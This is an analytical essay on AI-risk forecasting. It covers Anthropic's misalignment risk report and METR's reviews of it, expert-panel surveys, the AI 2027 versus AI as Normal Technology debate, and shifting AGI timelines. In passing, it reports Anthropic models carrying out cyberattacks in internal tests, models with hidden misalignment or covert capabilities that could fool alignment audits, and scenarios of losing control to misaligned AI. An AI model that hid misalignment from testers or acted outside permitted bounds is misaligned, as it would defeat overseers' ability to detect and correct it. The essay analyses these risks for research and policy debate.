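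| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's claim about the misalignment | Anthropic's claim about its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Expected harm is low | Likely to prevent catastrophe |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe |
| Unknown, severe and present only in certain contexts | Expected harm is low | Likely to prevent catastrophe |

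Two further claims are that Anthropic has considered the important pathways and that the risk of someone deliberately engineering misalignment is low.

Anthropic rated misalignment risk "very low" in February and "low" in August. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) links the change to the company's disclosure that three of its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. Yet The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic also wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". So Anthropic raised its rating to account for the chance that its own argument was wrong, whereas Liam Robins lowered his p(doom) for a similar reason. Because Anthropic gave no numbers, outsiders can't tell how large its adjustment was.

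METR reviewed two sections of this report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. The other review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), covers AI systems that speed up AI research. It drew on a larger investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026).

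| | Misalignment review, 20 October | Automated research review, 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Only the internal version of the report | The internal version and extensive other private data |
| Anthropic's rights | To veto publication or redact any part | To redact private information, while METR could disclose that it had done so |
| What Anthropic withheld | Nothing from the review | Most of the evidence METR found most informative, in the larger investigation |

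On automated research, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 2026 was low, but disagreed about whether AI had reached Anthropic's warning threshold. Anthropic had said it would start to worry when AI doubled the pace of progress from what it was before AI began to help. It judged that this had not happened yet, though it was less confident than before. METR thought it plausible that it had.

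The dispute was about a weak step in the argument, because METR had seen plenty of evidence and found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The dispute didn't change the risk level, but it undercut Anthropic's statement about the threshold. METR's clearest public disagreement is about the one claim with a number in it, which may not be a coincidence. A company and its reviewer can both call a risk "low" without noticing that they disagree, but this is harder when the question is whether progress has doubled.

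Anthropic said the evidence it withheld contained "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The worry is reasonable, but withholding the evidence leaves the public with METR's conclusions and little of what supports them. Readers had to rely much more on METR's judgment and independence in November 2026 than in 2025, when they could check most of its objections against the public report.

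### How independent the reviewer is

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to restrain it, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. These ties matter more when readers cannot see the evidence, though they don't make METR's arguments wrong.

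Anthropic still decides who reviews it. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could request an outside review of the August report but had not done so, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic also had Mythos 5 review the report, with access to internal messages, documents and code. Such a review may catch errors of fact, but it is poor evidence about whether Mythos 5 is hiding something.

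METR's access has since grown. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff were getting nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors, along with company hardware and a place to work. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, adds that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. The November documents show that the company can still redact what it considers confidential.

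A reviewer who only responds to a company's argument also has to work within the company's definitions. In early 2026 METR tried assessing the risk itself in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This let METR compare companies and choose which dangers to examine.

### What "very low" can mean

In its 2025 review, METR called the risk from Opus 4 "low" in the summary and "very low" in the conclusions, apparently without intending a difference. But in August 2026, a change from one of these ratings to the other made news.

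The words also fit very different views of the long-term danger. Suppose Anthropic publishes a report every six months for ten years, and each one finds a "very low" risk of catastrophe from the models it covers. If "very low" means 0.5%, the risk over all 20 reports is

1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 9.5%

which is close to Hubinger's figure. If it means 0.001%, the total is about 0.02%, well below the 0.12% that the skeptics of 2023 gave for existential catastrophe by 2100. Both kinds of reader could endorse all 20 reports. The real risk would not stay constant as models improve, and contributing to a catastrophe is not the same as causing extinction, but neither point makes the words any more precise.

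Anthropic had a reason to avoid numbers in 2025, since its staff did not agree on a precise figure and giving one would have suggested that they knew more than they did. It could have avoided this problem by giving a range or a separate figure from each person.

### What a number for each step would locate

No reviewer appears to have published an alternative probability for any of these risks. METR says which claims it doubts but doesn't assign probabilities to them.

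An invented example shows what such figures could add. It uses the August report's second kind of misalignment, which is severe and undetected. The developer and the reviewer both accept Anthropic's wording.

| Step | Anthropic's wording | Developer | Reviewer | Ratio | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model has such misalignment | Very unlikely | 0.2% | 4% | 20 | 88% |
| If so, it attempts something catastrophic | – | 10% | 10% | 1 | 0% |
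| If so, the safeguards fail | Somewhat likely to succeed | 30% | 45% | 1.5 | 12% |
| Product | | 0.006% | 0.18% | 30 | 100% |

These two parties agree about everything in words, but using numbers lets them see a thirtyfold gap, most of which comes from the first step. They would therefore do better to test whether Anthropic's audits can catch a model that knows it is being tested than to argue about safeguards. METR had already raised that question about Opus 4.

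The numbers would also have to show which claims depend on each other. Anthropic gives four arguments that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and none of them alone supports more than "unlikely". Two of them are that earlier models showed no sign of it and that the current models passed an alignment assessment. Suppose a reviewer starts at 10% and thinks each of these two arguments reduces the odds of misalignment tenfold. If the arguments are independent, the probability falls to 0.11%. But a model with strong covert capabilities could make both kinds of evidence worthless. If the reviewer sees a 10% chance of that, the probability falls only to 1.2%, about eleven times higher. A reviewer who wrote only "mostly agree" beside the claim about covert capabilities could therefore be hiding an elevenfold disagreement about the probability of severe hidden misalignment.

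## One expert panel asked about slow and rapid AI progress

Any estimate of AI risk by 2100 includes a guess about how quickly AI will improve. Two people can agree about how dangerous each future would be and still give different overall estimates, because one expects fast progress and the other doesn't. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried to separate the two judgments by asking a large panel to estimate the risk twice, once assuming slow progress and once assuming rapid progress.

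### Who is on the panel

FRI started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and surveys it every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also take part. The experts spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explain their forecasts in writing. FRI chose them because policymakers would be likely to consult them, whereas it chose the 22 participants in its 2023 study for their opposing views.

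According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, asking the same people repeatedly may help distinguish real changes of mind from noise. The review also lists framing, anchoring and participant selection as weaknesses of expert surveys, and the panel has had trouble with at least framing.

When the experts forecast a quantity, such as the share of American working hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030, they could give a range as well as a central figure. The median central figure for that share was 18%, and the median expert saw a one-in-four chance that it would be below 9%. Murphy and colleagues used such ranges to divide the total variation in the forecasts into uncertainty within each expert's own forecast (49%) and disagreement between experts (51%). If the experts all adopted the same central forecast, about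 half of the variation would therefore remain. The calculation covers only questions that allowed a range, and the variation in estimates of catastrophe could divide quite differently.

### The risk at each speed

The ninth survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. In its slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In its rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. For each scenario, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the same threshold as in the 2022 tournament.

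The first two columns of figures below are the experts' medians. The last two are calculated from those medians, one for someone who considers rapid progress unlikely and one for someone who expects it.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Total if rapid progress is 10% likely | Total if rapid progress is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.17% | 0.91% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 1.4% | 4.6% |
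| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 2.8% | 9.2% |

For 2100, the calculation is

total risk = P(rapid) × 10% + P(slow) × 2%

Raising the chance of rapid progress from 10% to 90% increases the total risk only from 2.8% to 9.2%. Two people who both accept the panel's conditional figures can differ by at most a factor of five in their estimates for 2100, whatever they believe about speed. If they differ by more, they must also disagree about how dangerous AI would be at a given speed.

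Evan Hubinger estimates a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. The median expert on the panel gives only a 5% chance to the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050, even if AI equals the best humans by 2030. Persuading the panel that progress will be rapid would therefore leave most of its experts well below Hubinger's estimate, even though they were asked about a less severe outcome with fourteen more years for it to happen.

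The risk in the rapid scenario also comes surprisingly late. Only a tenth of the 10% risk falls before the end of 2030, and half falls after 2050. The median expert seems to think people could live alongside such systems for decades before a catastrophe, if one comes at all.

The calculation leaves out the panel's third scenario, moderate progress. It also combines medians, which need not be exactly consistent with each other. The forecasts are conditional, so the fivefold ratio isn't necessarily the effect of speeding AI up. Governments that decide not to interfere could make both rapid progress and catastrophe more likely.

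### How likely the experts think rapid progress is

The formula requires the panel's probability of rapid progress. FRI appeared to have published one in November 2025, when it reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely resemble the rapid scenario and a 28% chance that it would most closely resemble the slow one.

But the experts had answered a different question. As the blogger titotal explains in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, FRI had asked them what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. A predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. The expected share is

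23% × 90% + 77% × 20% = 36%

With the same error rates, an expert who answered 23% would really be giving rapid progress only about a 4% chance. But nobody can apply this correction to the published figure, because some participants probably answered the simpler question they thought they had read. One superforecaster on the panel admitted doing so.

FRI corrected its report, which now gives the 23% as the predicted share of panelists. Ezra Karger defended asking about colleagues' views because FRI can score those predictions in 2030, when people may still be arguing about how fast progress was. He also said that the mistake had no large effect on the report's main findings. That seems fair, but this question came closest to asking whether AI will transform the world within five years. The better solution is titotal's suggestion to ask for the probability directly and add a scoreable question.

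The mistake affects the estimated risk of catastrophe less than leaving out moderate progress does. In the two-scenario formula, a 23% chance of rapid progress gives a total risk of 3.8% by 2100, and a 4% chance gives 2.3%. The published shares, taken at face value, leave 49% for moderate progress. The total is then 3.8% if moderate progress is as safe as slow progress, and 7.8% if it is as dangerous as rapid progress.

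The forum member who first noticed the mistake also objected that the slow scenario is already ambitious. It includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes by the end of 2030. If the objection is right, the panel has no scenario in which AI stalls, and calling so much progress "slow" may push people's answers upward.

Events since then suggest that the panel underestimated the pace of AI progress, at least in mathematics. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040, and a quarter of the experts gave less than 30%. This happened in September 2026. A reader who concludes that rapid progress is much more likely than the panel thought has reason to move towards the panel's 10% estimate for 2100, but would need some other reason to go beyond it.

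### What still divides people once the speed is fixed

Experts and superforecasters no longer differ much about speed. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) covers the April and May survey, in which the median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition required a commercial system that outperforms a highly skilled professional at 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. Assuming the panel does agree before 2100, the median expert expected this in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. In the 2022 tournament, which used a different definition, superforecasters had expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did.

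The panel's answers to a repeated question show part of this convergence. In 2025 and again in 2026, FRI asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale. On that scale, 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them.

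Superforecasters still seem to give lower probabilities of catastrophe. The superforecaster median that Liam Robins used in August 2026, 0.88% by 2050, is below even the experts' 1% for slow progress. The gap could range from negligible to nearly sixfold, depending on how likely the experts consider rapid progress. The superforecasters expect general AI slightly earlier than the experts do, so slower timelines can't explain the gap.

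The 2022 tournament's median estimates of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, 2.13% and 12%, are close to the panel's 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress. This is probably a coincidence, because assuming that general AI would arrive by 2070 had only slightly narrowed the gap between the tournament's extinction estimates.

So the more important disagreements concern what happens after AI becomes powerful. In the written explanations from the ninth survey, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws first. Joe Carlsmith and Nate Soares had argued over a similar question about five years earlier.

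A survey could test how much this matters by asking experts to assume a particular response instead of a particular speed of AI progress. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports something close to this test. When its experts assumed that people would adopt pragmatic safety measures, the number of risks with more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome fell from 18 to five. The paper's definition of catastrophe was much looser than the panel's, so we can't apply the result directly to the panel's question.

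The other disagreement is about what counts as a catastrophe caused by AI. With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two-thirds of the risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming so involved in everything that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Others treated dangers such as war or disease as separate, so two people could expect the same pandemic and disagree about whether to attribute it to AI.

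The panel's economic forecasts also suggest that it expects society to absorb powerful AI slowly. In the next survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 under rapid progress, with a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. The concerned group of 2023 had given a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Someone who expects that much growth and someone who shares the panel's view could both believe that AI will equal the best humans by 2030, yet expect very different worlds.

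Forecasters can also arrive at similar medians for different reasons. In an earlier Forecasting Research Institute survey, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts but disagreed deeply in their written explanations, for instance over whether the boom in data centres was a financial bubble.

### Smaller disasters

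In the ninth survey, FRI also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster put the probability at 70%, the median expert at 62%, and the median member of the public at 35%, so the superforecasters are not generally calmer about AI. Both forecasting groups thought that such an event, if it happened, had an even chance of happening by 2035. They were most often thinking of cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

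Any catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would also meet this lower threshold, so dividing the probability of a catastrophe by the probability of a disaster gives the chance people assign to a catastrophe if an AI disaster happens. That chance is about 1.3% (0.88 / 70) for the superforecasters and between 1.6% and 8.1% for the experts, depending on which speed of progress they expect. The superforecasters are more confident than the experts that AI will do serious harm, but apparently also more confident that the harm will stay limited.

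Which group looks more worried therefore depends on whether the threshold is 50 deaths or about 800 million.

### The directive that did not count

FRI also asked the panel when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Experts who expected a restriction early noted that Anthropic had already voluntarily withheld its Mythos model, and took this as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected one later argued that governments usually regulate the use of a product rather than its release.

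The survey closed on 10 June. Two days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to switch off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. It understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but it considered the vulnerabilities involved minor. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, as Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

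FRI ruled that the order did not count, because Anthropic had already released the models. That ruling follows the question's wording, but the order arguably shows a government's willingness to intervene more strongly than a delayed launch would have, since it withdrew products that people were already using. The order also supports both sets of forecasters, because a government acted much sooner than most of the panel expected, and it restricted use rather than release, as those who expected a late restriction had predicted.

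A second case that month also tested the wording. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that White House officials wanted OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. This time the government acted before release, but it made a request, which OpenAI accepted. It is less clear whether the company could have refused. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* cites sources who say that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn him against releasing the model without approval. The government dropped the limits in July after its own testing, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). FRI said it would monitor whether the case met the criteria.

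Both events bear on whether governments would respond in time to a dangerous AI, which accounts for much of the panel's disagreement once the speed of progress is fixed. A skeptic can point out that officials took a leading model off the market within hours, while a pessimist can reply that they acted over what Anthropic called a misunderstanding and reversed the decision in less than three weeks. Opponents who choose government action as a crux would benefit from agreeing beforehand on how each of them would update after a near miss, such as the recall of a released model or a request backed by a threat.

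## What the authors of AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology agree and disagree on

Much of the public argument about AI takes place in essays and interviews, where people rarely give a probability for each step of their argument. AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology, two widely read texts from April 2025, describe very different futures, and their authors later tried to work out in writing where they disagreed.

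*AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, AI advances during 2027 from writing all of a leading company's code to superintelligence, meaning it outperforms the best humans at virtually everything. It advances mainly through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research faster. Kokotajlo and his coauthors thought this pace was plausible but faster than they expected. When they published the scenario, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top humans at virtually everything was 2028, while Lifland's and Larsen's was 2031.

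The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote the other text, *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still be important. They expect AI to change the world at the pace of earlier inventions, because a better model has little effect until companies build products with it, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. In a later guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they cite air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks.

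*AI as Normal Technology* also argues that people can keep control of AI systems without first solving alignment, and that doing so is not especially hard. This argument is largely separate from its economic claim that AI will spread slowly, so a reader could accept the economic claim, reject the argument about control, and not be committed to a low estimate of risk.

### The joint statement

In July 2025, Larsen and Kapoor attended a workshop at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). With the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, they spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future, and to their surprise found none. Carlini then drafted a statement that both sides revised and published that November, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed on these forecasts:

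- AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything as well as top humans. Automating part of AI research will speed up progress, but not dramatically, because the remaining parts will hold it back.
- If companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, the result will not be normal at all.
- AI may outscore human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028.
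- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. Even at the end of that year, none of them would be very surprised if AI could not reliably book a flight to Paris.
- AI will matter at least as much as the internet.

AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology also agree that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that independent auditors should examine the leading models. Both sides want governments to build technical expertise, and both want useful AI to spread through the economy. They think any rapid AI self-improvement inside a company would be dangerous if the company kept it secret.

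The statement gives dates but no probability of catastrophe. By the time it was written, Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI had moved to 2030, Larsen's to 2033 and Lifland's to 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

Narayanan and Kapoor said that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the decade, their view "has failed and/or is no longer useful". They also conceded that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. But they don't think a single product launch should change anyone's mind. When some readers adopted their view after GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, the two called this strange, because their argument never required models to stop improving.

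The *AI 2027* side named no equivalent outcome in the statement, but it expected strong AGI within ten years, so a decade without strong AGI would count against its view. The scenario also made many predictions for specific dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and put progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July they raised this estimate to about 75%.

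As a sharper test, one reader of the statement asked the *AI 2027* side whether the acceleration it expects would begin if AI did 60–70% of the work of AI research by 2027 while humans still supplied the original ideas. The two sides' general descriptions of the future don't settle this case, which is the one most likely to come up first.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

| Question | *AI 2027* authors | Narayanan and Kapoor | Could evidence from the next few years settle it? |
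|---|---|---|---|
| Does automating AI research lead quickly to superintelligence? | Yes, more likely than not | No, because AI also needs slow feedback from the real world | Probably the best candidate |
| How fast will AI spread? | Gradually at first, then very fast after strong AGI | Gradually throughout | Only the first part |
| Does greater intelligence bring power? | Yes, and other controls will fail as AI becomes superhuman | Mostly not, because the limits lie outside the AI | Hardly |
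| Will institutions respond well enough? | Not at the present pace of development | They can, with serious reform | Hardly |

Both sides expect AI to spread gradually until strong AGI arrives, so a slow year for adoption is almost no evidence for one view over the other (a Bayes factor of about 1). The same is true of benchmark records, which both sides also expect. Very fast adoption before strong AGI would be informative, since it would surprise everyone who signed the statement.

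Automated research is a better test, but the two sides don't give it the same importance. Scott Alexander, another *AI 2027* author, treats recursive self-improvement as a crux. Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed it in their essay because they think an AI that improves its own design will still run into the same outside obstacles. In the CSET workshop report, *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) warn that new data may not resolve the dispute. Some participants thought researchers' heavy use of AI looked like the start of a feedback loop, while others compared it to replacing paper with spreadsheets. Even heavier use would fit either description.

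Narayanan and Kapoor made one prediction about intelligence and power that people can check soon. They said AI would not meaningfully outperform trained human teams with simple software at forecasting events such as elections, because humans are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. The best AI systems now do at least as well as top human forecasters, so this prediction may fail. If it does, we will learn that forecasting had more room for improvement than they thought. We still won't know whether a much better forecaster could take power from people who don't want to give it up, because no such forecaster exists to test.

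The question about institutions is hard to test because the answer depends on what people choose to do. Narayanan and Kapoor call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction". If governments respond badly to an AI disaster, the two could reply that governments ignored their advice. *AI 2027* has a similar defence, since its authors are campaigning for a slowdown that would prevent the future it predicts.

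### Arguments extracted from podcasts

Narayanan and Kapoor trace the dispute to different beliefs about cause and effect, in particular about how technology changes society. *Why They Disagree*, the study of Lex Fridman's podcast first released in December 2025, found the same pattern among a much larger set of speakers. Its three authors used language models to analyse what guests had said about AI between 2018 and early 2026:

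1. Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately broke each guest's argument into a conclusion and the premises supporting it. A third, GPT-4.1, compared their work with the source and produced a final version.
2. The models labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgment. They also filled in premises that a speaker seemed to assume but never stated.
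3. They paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. This gave 9,182 pairs, and in 82% of them the same person could not hold both conclusions.
4. Within those pairs, they looked for premises that contradict each other, and asked which contradictions would disappear if another were resolved. Those that would remain are the roots of the disagreement.

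| Kind of premise | Share of premises in the arguments | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definition | about 5% | about 4% |

Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but their forecasts differ. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for countermeasures to keep up, while Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves. They also disagree about cause and effect, with LeCun expecting good AI systems to contain the bad ones and Yampolskiy arguing that an existential failure leaves no second chance.

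The models found more conflict over values when they analysed another topic, whether AI companions can replace human relationships, so it is less likely that they simply overlook values. But speakers left 42.5% of their value judgments unstated, and the result depends on how well the models inferred these. Two human reviewers had no objection to 196 of the 200 arguments they checked, but their check covered the extraction of the arguments, which is easier to verify than the judgment about which contradictions are roots.

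The larger limitation is that the method uses no probabilities. Suppose one guest thinks there is a 1% chance that AI escapes human control and another thinks there is a 40% chance. Both might say that AI could escape control, and the models would find no contradiction, even though this step alone makes one guest's risk estimate forty times the other's. Two guests may also contradict each other on five causal claims that hardly affect their estimates and on one forecast that accounts for nearly the whole gap. Counting contradictions would then make the dispute look mainly causal. The 40.1% is a share of the contradictions, so it cannot be compared with the shares of a gap calculated from Carlsmith's six steps.

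The researchers hope experiments can narrow causal disagreements, but the CSET workshop suggests that people with different causal beliefs may also disagree about what an experiment shows. A good test came in November 2026.

### One report, different reactions

METR's investigation of AI research at Anthropic provided the kind of evidence the workshop had asked for. METR combined scores from many tests, mostly with checkable answers, into a single index. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the extra speed by October 2026, but the public version of its report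 omits the evidence for ruling out faster growth in computing power as the cause.

On these figures, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be:

1 + 80% × 0.9 = 1.72

With the lowest ratio, 1.1, the result would be only 1.08.

The *AI 2027* team has changed its forecasts the most. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, meaning AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. In August, Kokotajlo, the boldest of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They cite METR's report as the biggest single reason for the change. They also give AI that can automate all white-collar work a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, which is hard to reconcile with the joint forecast of no strong AGI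 before 2029. Because one side has changed its forecasts, the two sides now have a near-term disagreement that the workshop's participants could not find.

Their calculation is less secure than the new date suggests. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 by November. They kept the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and in half of these the superhuman researcher arrived by February 2027. But a model that gave such a low probability to what happened may be wrong, and the few simulations that fit are a weak guide to what comes next. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. The forecasters' record does count in their favour, since they had pushed their dates back in 2025 when progress was slower than they expected. They brought them forward again in the spring because of progress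 in coding (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

Narayanan had already seen similar evidence in September, when Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research AI was leading. He replied that handing tasks to AI is a long way from automating a whole process, and even further from faster progress or an intelligence explosion. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, he observed, but they still need engineers and ship products only moderately faster. METR's report did find faster progress, at least on tests with clear answers.

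On 10 November, the day Lifland and colleagues published their new dates, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) reported in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* a growing gap between AI's performance on checkable tasks and its weaker performance on open-ended ones. They had asked leading AI agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test regularly. If reviewers started accepting the papers, Kapoor and colleagues would lose one of their main reasons for thinking that self-improvement is not close, but they would still expect outside obstacles to slow its effects.

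Narayanan and Kapoor's position on self-improvement has shifted a little. In 2025 they wrote that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself. In July, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework in *What will be left for us to work on?* as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. In September he added that fully autonomous self-improvement could break human control, and that regulators should concentrate on it. *AI 2027* is compatible with this view of the risk.

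### Patel's change of mind

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2025 that human-level AI was not imminent, because models could not keep learning on the job as people do. Earlier in 2026, he would still have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

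Patel cites METR's report and the companies' own data. Claude led more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the researchers who used AI agents most heavily increased their use from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 a day over one summer. Patel also gives a great deal of weight to mathematics, where an AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that AI proves things well but shows little sign of asking deep questions. Patel replies that AI research needs fewer deep questions than mathematics does, because companies mainly want to know which training recipe works best, and an AI can try enormous numbers of recipes.

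That argument lets Patel keep most of his old view. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still thinks weak learning ability limits what AI can do in ordinary jobs, but he no longer thinks it prevents AI from automating AI research. Kapoor and colleagues disagree with him about AI research because they think research at the frontier is open-ended.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, finds such sudden changes odd because the companies had been describing their acceleration for months. Mowshowitz asks what people had expected METR to find inside Anthropic. People who trusted the companies should have changed their views earlier. For those who didn't, METR's report was new evidence because it came from outside the company.

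Patel's announcement and the *AI 2027* update were both about dates, and neither translates directly into a risk figure. On the expert panel's medians, going from doubting rapid progress to expecting it raises the risk of catastrophe by at most a factor of five. Paul Christiano was more explicit about danger in an interview with Patel that month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow a government within a year if nobody slows down, and a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can.

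### Kokotajlo and Erdil

On 27 November Patel published a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. In 2025 Erdil expected human-level AI in 2045 or later, and his median for full automation is now 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) says they disagree mainly about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. Erdil puts the chance at around 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

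Erdil traces this to the "software-only singularity", the idea that AI can keep improving itself enormously with a roughly fixed supply of computer chips and real-world data. Ten years of progress might then take six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for such a singularity is too weak to justify high confidence. Kokotajlo expects fully automated research, which could start one, as early as 2027.

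The second crux is how AI systems far more powerful than people would treat them, and whether the fact that today's systems mostly seem nice tells us much about that. A rough calculation shows why it matters. The risk from an explosion before 2029 is

P(explosion) × P(disaster if there is one)

Kokotajlo's first number is between 50% and 100%, and Erdil's is about 20%, so this crux can make their risk figures differ by a factor of 2.5 to 5. Any larger gap has to come from the second crux. Definitions also matter. When Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone within a few years, Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that without a substantial slowdown, people will probably lose control to misaligned AI.

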